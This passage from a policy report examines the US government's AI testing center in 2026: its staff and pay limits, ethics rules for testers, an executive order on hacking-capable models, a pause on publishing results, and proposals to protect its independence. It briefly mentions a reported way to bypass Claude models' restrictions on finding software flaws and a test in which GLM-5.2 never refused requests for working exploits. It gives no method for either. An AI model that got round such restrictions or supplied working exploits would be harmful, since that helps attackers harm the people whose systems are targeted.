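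The center had $15 million in 2026, including a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. That would support about 33 people, using the same method that yields 57 for IFP's $26 million center. The $10 million appropriation alone would support 22, so the center may struggle to keep its present staff once the loan runs out.

The difference from Britain may already affect results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British testers found but none that the American center found. The center may have reported weaknesses privately.

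### Layoffs and departures

In spring 2024, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, added five people to the center's leadership, which already included Elizabeth Kelly, the director, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. One of them, Paul Christiano, had led OpenAI's work on aligning its models and became the center's head of AI safety.

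Federal employees usually start with one or two years of probation, during which an agency can dismiss them fairly easily. In February 2025 the Trump administration was firing probationary employees across the government, and all of those at NIST expected to lose their jobs, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which described the center as "gutted". Kelly had taken charge only a year earlier, so most of the people the center had hired from outside government were probably still on probation.

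The layoffs seem to have been smaller than people feared. NIST laid off 73 employees, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, but the summary gives no figure for the center. Kelly also left that February. The center still had enough people to run tests, and by September it was publishing results on Chinese models.

NIST as a whole lost far more people through resignations and similar departures. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Stine, who directs NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said the agency had lost more than 700 positions between Trump taking office and early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, from January 2025, gave NIST's staff as 3,400. That is still the usual figure, but it is probably now too high, since the lost positions equal about a fifth of it. Stine's laboratory, which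 does not include the center, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left.

Collin Burns, the director who lasted four days in April 2026, was a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* said the administration had pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic.

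The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A department official said the appointment had always been interim (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one in early November. ABC News reported other departures too. The White House plan that Reuters described includes three senior officials, who would make up about a tenth of the staff.

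In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited engineers, biologists and hacking experts to contact the center. By September 30, 2026, none of the center's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. A staff of 30 would average five people per team, so one resignation could remove most of a team's knowledge of a subject.

The center requires its employees to be US citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule makes sense for work that involves national security, but it excludes many researchers at American AI companies, which recruit heavily from abroad.

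### The pay ceiling

In 2025, the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington stopped at $195,200, while Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research jobs with base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $500,000, plus shares. A researcher who left a $400,000 salary for the top of the federal scale would lose $204,800 a year, as well as the shares, which can be worth more than the salary at a fast-growing company.

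Even if the law let the center match such salaries, it could not afford many of them. IFP estimates that the $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees. If each cost another $204,800, it would pay for only 18.

Some good people join despite the lower pay. Transformer reported that the center was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and Christiano was still there more than two years after joining. Xander Davies of the British institute chose to work in government instead of at a technology company in San Francisco. But the people most willing to accept a pay cut have probably applied already, so the next 30 researchers may be harder to find than the first 30.

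Researchers may also worry about whether the job will last. Transformer argued that writing the center into law could help it attract staff by making it more stable, and would cost much less than matching company salaries.

### Ways around the ceiling

NIST has several ways to pay researchers more or to bring in people who are not on its payroll. The average federal hire took about 100 days in fiscal year 2023, but hiring times for each route at the center do not appear to be public, so the speeds in the table are rough.

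| Route | Who can use it | Speed | Pay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior scientific and senior-level posts | Leading researchers and team leads | Slow, because NIST needs an approved senior post | Up to $225,700 in 2025 |
| Excepted service | People in jobs that qualify for an exception | Faster, with no ordinary competition | Depends on the exception |
| Critical technical experts | Up to 15 people, if H.R. 9363 passes | Probably fast, but Congress has to act first | Up to about $290,000, the vice president's official salary in 2025 |
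| Temporary assignments | Staff of universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits | Weeks to months, once both employers agree | The employers negotiate who pays |
| Fellowships | Mostly researchers early in their careers | Two application rounds a year | Well below a senior salary |
| Contractor employment | Anyone the contractor can recruit | Months through an existing contractor, well over a year through a new laboratory | Contractor sets pay and charges overhead |

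The senior posts are the most familiar route, and IFP recommends them for experienced researchers. Their higher pay would close only about 15 percent of the gap with a $400,000 salary, though that might be enough to persuade someone who already wanted the job.

IFP also suggests the excepted service, a category of federal jobs that agencies can fill without the usual competition. This mainly speeds up hiring. It does not by itself raise pay, so NIST would need separate authority to exceed the pay ceiling. Excepted employees often serve two years of probation instead of one, which may worry candidates who remember the mass firings of probationary employees in February 2025.

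H.R. 9363 would do more about pay, with a top salary that would close almost half of the gap. Paying 15 experts at that level would cost about $1.4 million a year more than paying them at the ordinary ceiling, which is affordable on the bill's $20 million a year. The bill caps the number of experts who can be paid this much at 15, a limit Representative Obernolte tried to remove. The cap would not matter much at first, since 15 people would be half of the center's present staff, but in a center of 185 it would leave most of the senior researchers on lower pay.

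Temporary assignments can get around the pay ceiling. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an agency can borrow someone for up to two years and extend the assignment for another two. The person stays on the home employer's payroll, so a computer science professor who earns $300,000 would not have to take a pay cut. The agency can reimburse all, some or none of the salary. Companies cannot lend staff under the act, so the center could not borrow a researcher from Anthropic or OpenAI this way.

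Nonprofits that lend staff to the government may have their own ties to those companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, a senior White House adviser in 2021 and 2022, used the act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. A major investor in Anthropic had funded the Georgetown center, and critics saw a conflict of interest. Any benefit to Anthropic was remote, because the company was new and had not yet released Claude. A similar loan to the Commerce center would be more sensitive today, because the person on loan might be testing Anthropic's models.

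Fellows are cheaper to hire but know less about the newest models. The center's Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real work, takes part in a research associateship program run by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The program takes applications in February and August, so a candidate who misses one round waits six months for the next. IFP would like a NIST foundation, if Congress creates one, to pay for larger fellowship programs.

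NIST is used to relying on visitors. In January 2025 it had about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs, roughly one for each employee. Guests paid by their home institutions cost NIST little, but they have their own research to do, so they are better suited to a project on better statistics than to urgent testing of a newly released model.

Using contractors would reduce the center's hiring problem because they can pay market salaries, but the center would still need to hire its own experts to oversee them.

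### New positions and "tours of duty"

The administration's 2027 request includes 34 new positions for AI work, according to the House Science Committee. If they all went to the center, its staff would roughly double. The positions would pay an average of about $146,000, far below the $225,700 ceiling. If NIST paid five of the new hires the maximum, the other 29 would average about $132,000, so the request seems to allow for a few top salaries at most. Salaries near the average may be enough to hire people who maintain software or analyze results, but they are unlikely to attract many researchers who have trained a frontier model.

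Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing on July 22, 2026, that recruiting for government was difficult, especially when experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organization that could "recruit high-talented people to come for tours of duty" testing models, FedScoop reported.

Two-year terms would limit how much pay researchers lose by joining the center. Someone who gives up $204,800 a year loses about $410,000 over two years. A well-paid researcher might accept that for an interesting job, but would not give up that much every year for a whole career. Experience of building models also goes out of date quickly, so regular newcomers would keep the center in touch with how companies work.

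Turnover reduces the amount of work a center gets done, though. Suppose it takes four months to fill each post and another four for a newcomer to learn the center's tests. If people stay for two years, the center gets 20 months of full work out of every 28, or 71 percent. If they stay for four years, it gets 44 months out of 52, or 85 percent. In a center with 30 posts, the difference equals the work of about four people. Short tours therefore make most sense for the few jobs that require recent company experience, with permanent staff to maintain the tests and keep results comparable from year to year.

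### The revolving door

Researchers on short government tours may soon want jobs at the companies they are testing. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to judge its models leniently, and one who has just left Anthropic may favor former colleagues. Either could also learn about one company's unreleased models and then go to work for a rival.

Federal ethics rules address much of the potential for conflicts of interest while a person works for the government. It is a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job. A tester with a large stake in OpenAI would have to sell it or not work on OpenAI's models. The government can let people defer the tax on such a sale, but shares in a private company may be hard to sell. A company also cannot top up a federal employee's salary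 as payment for government work.

Employees normally stay out of specific matters that involve a company they worked for in the past year. The period is two years if the company gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 before they joined the government. Agencies can make exceptions to both rules.

These recusals are awkward for a small testing center. A new employee from Anthropic or OpenAI might have to stay off part or all of a report like the one on GLM-5.2, which included both companies' models. The restriction would last for half of a two-year tour. If the center made exceptions to get the work done, it would lose some of the protection the recusals provide.

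The rules on what people do after they leave are weaker. Former employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally, such as the test of a particular model. Senior employees also may not lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. But in 2025 the one-year ban generally applied only to people with basic pay of at least about $195,000, not counting the supplement for expensive cities. Nobody on the ordinary pay scale had basic pay that high, so the ban would not have covered most testers. It would be more likely to cover the highly paid experts in H.R. 9363.

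These rules generally do not stop a tester from taking a research job at a company whose models they have just tested, because they restrict lobbying, which a researcher who goes back to building models does not need to do. Laws against disclosing trade secrets still apply, but it would be hard to prove that a former tester had used a rival's idea.

Whether the rules apply also depends on how the center brings someone in. Most of them apply to people on loan under the 1970 act. They usually do not apply to guest researchers and contractors' employees, because these people are not federal employees. NIST therefore has to put similar limits in their agreements.

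Congress could ban testers from working for the companies whose models they tested until two years after leaving the center. Few researchers would agree to this, because with a two-year tour it would keep them away from the field's main employers for four years. A six-month ban with pay would be more realistic. If 15 people left each year, paying each of them half a year's salary at the ordinary ceiling would cost about $1.5 million, or 15 percent of the center's current appropriation. It would be cheaper to have someone with no ties to a company check each result about its models, though a team of five may not always include such a person.

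Burns's removal is a poor guide to handling these conflicts. The usual rules would have made Burns sell any large stake in Anthropic and stay out of specific matters involving the company for a year. That would have hampered a director, since Anthropic is one of the main developers the center tests. But if past work at a leading AI company disqualifies people altogether, Kratsios's tours of duty will have few candidates, because those companies employ most of the people with the experience he wants.

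## Who directs the center, what it may publish and how it gets access to models

The center's director formally reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary, but White House officials helped run the center for much of 2026. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two of them to co-manage it, according to a report from The Information that Reuters summarized. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on defending computer networks. If that account is right, the department gave up some control before the public dispute began.

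In May, the center announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and its director, Chris Fall, said in the release that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. According to a source in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026), officials soon told the center to take the announcement down because the White House was still working on an executive order about AI.

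### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed that order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It does not mention the center and gives the main jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to create a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release. A model that is good enough at hacking is called a "covered frontier model".

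| Task | Who leads | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified tests and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Decide whether a particular model is covered | Director of the NSA | Not named |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | Consulted |
| Run a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Not named |

Consultation can range from a phone call to writing most of the tests. Reuters reported in October that the center had a role in the framework, but the order leaves the decision about each model to the NSA.

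There is a reasonable case for involving the NSA, which employs people who know how real attacks work and can keep its test questions secret. However, the order's tests cover only hacking. As written, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking, although biological weapons are one of the center's main concerns.

Developers who take part can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners get the model before the public does, so the government may have access to it well over a month before general release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Thirty days is enough time for initial tests, since the center and its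 British counterpart published hacking tests of Kimi K3 a week after its release, but probably not for an experiment on how much a model helps novices.

The order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organizations should do the technical work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on AI security, which could include joint testing. Several agencies now had a claim to work that the Commerce center had been doing since the Biden administration.

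### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The center could continue testing and share its findings with other agencies. Some officials objected that the order gave the center's existing work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

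Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 and copied Lutnick, whose department houses the center. He asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". That is a milder request than the one in his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), which calls for the center to "resume publishing". Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency and the center to work together. He argued mainly on grounds of competition, saying that published tests help American researchers and testing companies and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

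In July, the center published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which included scores for American models only for comparison. In late 2024, the center and the British institute published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. There appears to be no similar public report on an American model from 2026.

In August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on November 8. The story still described the center as having stopped, which is too strong for July but fairly describes what the public learned from the center about the newest American models.

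### Restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Meanwhile, on June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for records about the government's AI policy, wrote in its brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), that the bureau had never used its export powers this way. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal said in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that this was the first known case of the government essentially telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public.

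According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned it of a way to bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The new classified tests did not exist yet. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

In the same month, the offices led by Cairncross and Kratsios, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

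The administration finished its framework around August 1 and went over it with selected companies on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but that the administration did not plan to publish it or name the trusted partners. According to Protect Democracy's brief, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

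People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, so it does not cover the Chinese models in the center's public reports. The center has published least about the American models that the framework does cover.

In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, Semafor reported. Protect Democracy had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

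### The move toward the White House

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar to coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It is unclear what authority Clayton or the Force has over the center.

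On October 12, The Information reported the plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

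An informal arrangement is harder to challenge than a formal one. A written transfer of the center would show who was responsible for it, and Congress could forbid spending on the new arrangement. If a White House official calls the acting director and asks for a report to be delayed, there may be no written record.

### Coordination and independence

The first of the administration's two main reasons is coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department were a reason to move the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. The center's tests have little value if the officials who need the results never see them. Critics of the arrangement might accept part of this argument, since H.R. 9363, the House bill to establish the center in law, would guarantee it a place in White House discussions of AI. Some people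 also told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The other reason is security. The order to stop publishing came as officials worried that criminals could use advanced models for hacking or biological weapons. Detailed reports can help criminals do this. For example, the center found that GLM-5.2 never refused ExploitBench's requests for working attacks. That finding is useful to a hospital choosing software, but a criminal could also use it to pick a free model.

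That is a reason to leave some details out of a report, but not to withhold the whole report. A score on a set of hacking puzzles is of little use to an attacker, and the companies publish similar scores for their own models. Security also doesn't seem to require more secrecy about the framework's general rules than about test results for a model that anyone can download.

Critics fear that officials will change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope is for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy that serves the public. The AP story compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Buyers can use those results partly because carmakers cannot get bad ones withheld. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered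 the center's findings, but readers have reason to discount favorable reports because officials choose which ones to publish.

Companies may also become less open with the center about flaws in their models. OpenAI called for a stronger center shortly before the order to stop publishing, so at least one developer valued it. A developer has good reason to show a serious flaw to government scientists who will help fix it, but much less reason if the information could also reach officials who might immediately shut the model down.

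The center's distance from the White House may matter less than the rules it works under, though. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had a record of publishing before it joined the prime minister's office, disclosed its own testing accident the month after the move. The American center had lost two directors and some of its freedom to publish before the October plan became public.

### How the center gets models

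The center signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements gave the center access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced later, brought the total to five companies. Neither announcement included Meta.

Testing before release is therefore normal for these companies, but it depends on their cooperation. Important details include how many days the testers get, whether the company turns off safeguards, and whether the version they test is the one it later sells. The center does not appear to have published the full agreements, so outsiders cannot compare the terms. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either.

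The order's framework adds a second route to model access. A company that uses it can expect protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and the order also mentions limits on how the government may use what it learns. Protect Democracy's brief, citing press reports, describes stricter terms, under which the model would sit in a high-security environment that logs all access and even the company's own employees would face restrictions on using it during the 30-day review. If so, a company that relies on its newest model for research could lose some use of it for a month.

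Secure storage would also matter because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, the government would create an obvious target for spies if it collected details of the most capable models in one place. A center that tests models through a company's online service holds less information that spies could steal.

A company that refuses access faces no consequences under the agreements or the order. The order explicitly does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The center can still test the model as an ordinary customer once it is on sale, but by then the public already has it and its safeguards are on. Of the bills in Congress, the one from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make testing compulsory and assign it to the Energy Department.

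The government has other kinds of leverage. It buys a great deal of software, and in August large technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). It can also use export controls, as it did with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had named Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute between them over military uses of the company's technology.

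There is no public evidence that the government has punished a company for declining a test. Anthropic's troubles arose from other disputes, and its agreement with the center did not protect it. But companies know that the government has these powers, which makes it harder to tell how voluntary the framework is. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the framework has no legal basis. That argument is stronger if companies feel unable to refuse, because the government needs little authority to examine a model that a company freely offers.

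### Protecting the director

Congress could protect the center's independence in several ways, and the bills now before it contain only fragments of them.

It could, for example, give the director a five-year term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. H.R. 9363 would have the commerce secretary appoint the director and does not appear to set a term. A protected term might have let Collin Burns keep the job in April, but only if it had started before the hiring process was complete. It would not have prevented Fall's resignation in July, which came without a public explanation (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

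A fixed term does little to protect a director unless the law also limits dismissal. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. Courts have traditionally allowed Congress to limit the dismissal of some officials whom a department head appoints. But the Supreme Court has become less tolerant of such limits since 2020, so one that protects the center's director might not survive a lawsuit.

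A law should also deal with vacancies, which were the more lasting problem in 2026. At present the acting director also runs all of NIST. The law could require a permanent appointment within four months and make the center's senior scientist the acting director until then.

### A rule for publication

A publication rule would have addressed the June dispute most directly. Congress could require the center to publish each completed evaluation within 60 days, except for passages that would reveal classified information or a trade secret, or give practical help to an attacker. An official would have to sign a written reason for each omission and send the full report to the committees that oversee the center.

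No pending bill appears to include such a rule. The closest proposal is in a September letter about the framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. They accept that the government may need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but say that the standards, requirements and structure must be public. Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" also favors publication but would let officials decide what is possible.

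Under a rule like this, Cairncross and the other officials could not have paused every report because of a general worry about hacking. They would have had to defend specific cuts in each one. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would probably have come out much as they did, and a report on an American model could have appeared without its most dangerous details.

Officials could still avoid the rule by having the NSA run the test, and Order 14409 makes that easier. Congress could partly close this gap by requiring the center to produce an unclassified summary whenever it contributes to a classified evaluation.

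H.R. 9363 requires the center to get a company's consent before publishing information the company provided. It is unclear whether this includes test scores for a model the company lent. If it does, each developer could block publication of its own bad results, so the bill should say that scores belong to the center.

The Freedom of Information Act is a poor substitute for publication. Protect Democracy made its first requests on August 7, and by September 1 no agency had produced a record. Developers replace their models so quickly that even a successful request may yield a report on a model that few people still use.

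### Scientists, inspectors and Congress

An outside scientific board could review the center's choice of tests before the results were in and check that the center did not favor American models. NIST already has an outside committee that reviews its programs and reports to Congress each year, so there is precedent for such a board. For advice on AI risks, the White House has instead asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report, according to the Associated Press. The president appoints that council's members.

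A board could have told Congress that a report was finished and its methods were sound, which would have made the delay more embarrassing, although it could not have overruled the order to stop publishing. To do this, its members would need to see unpublished work, and some would need security clearances.

The Commerce Department's inspector general can investigate interference at the center without a new law. But the June instruction came at least partly from the White House, which has no inspector general. If the three senior officials move there, the department's inspector general will have a harder time examining their work. Inspectors general also lack job security. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

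It would be simpler for the center to report to Congress regularly. Every three months, it could list the evaluations it had finished, which ones it had published, and who had asked it to delay the rest. Members would then have learned about the June order from the center rather than from a newspaper. The Senate's 2027 spending bills add reporting requirements, but those concern how agencies spend money, so a report on delays would need its own provision. It would help only if members were willing to press the officials it named.

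### Money from the companies

Of the safeguards in the draft laws, limits on company money are the most detailed, but the EPIC Act would still let the board of NIST's proposed foundation decide how much influence donors could have. A stricter law would bar gifts from any company whose models the center had tested in the past two years or expected to test soon. It could still let companies provide free access to their models for testing, because the center would otherwise have to pay the companies it was examining.

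This ban on gifts would have changed little in 2026. There is no sign that a company's money led to the order to stop publishing or the removal of Burns. Companies had other ways to influence the government. One company apparently prompted action against Anthropic with a warning, and only a selected group could see the framework. A rule requiring officials to record such contacts would have been more useful that year, but the ban will matter more if Congress keeps the center's funding at $10 million and the center starts looking for money elsewhere.
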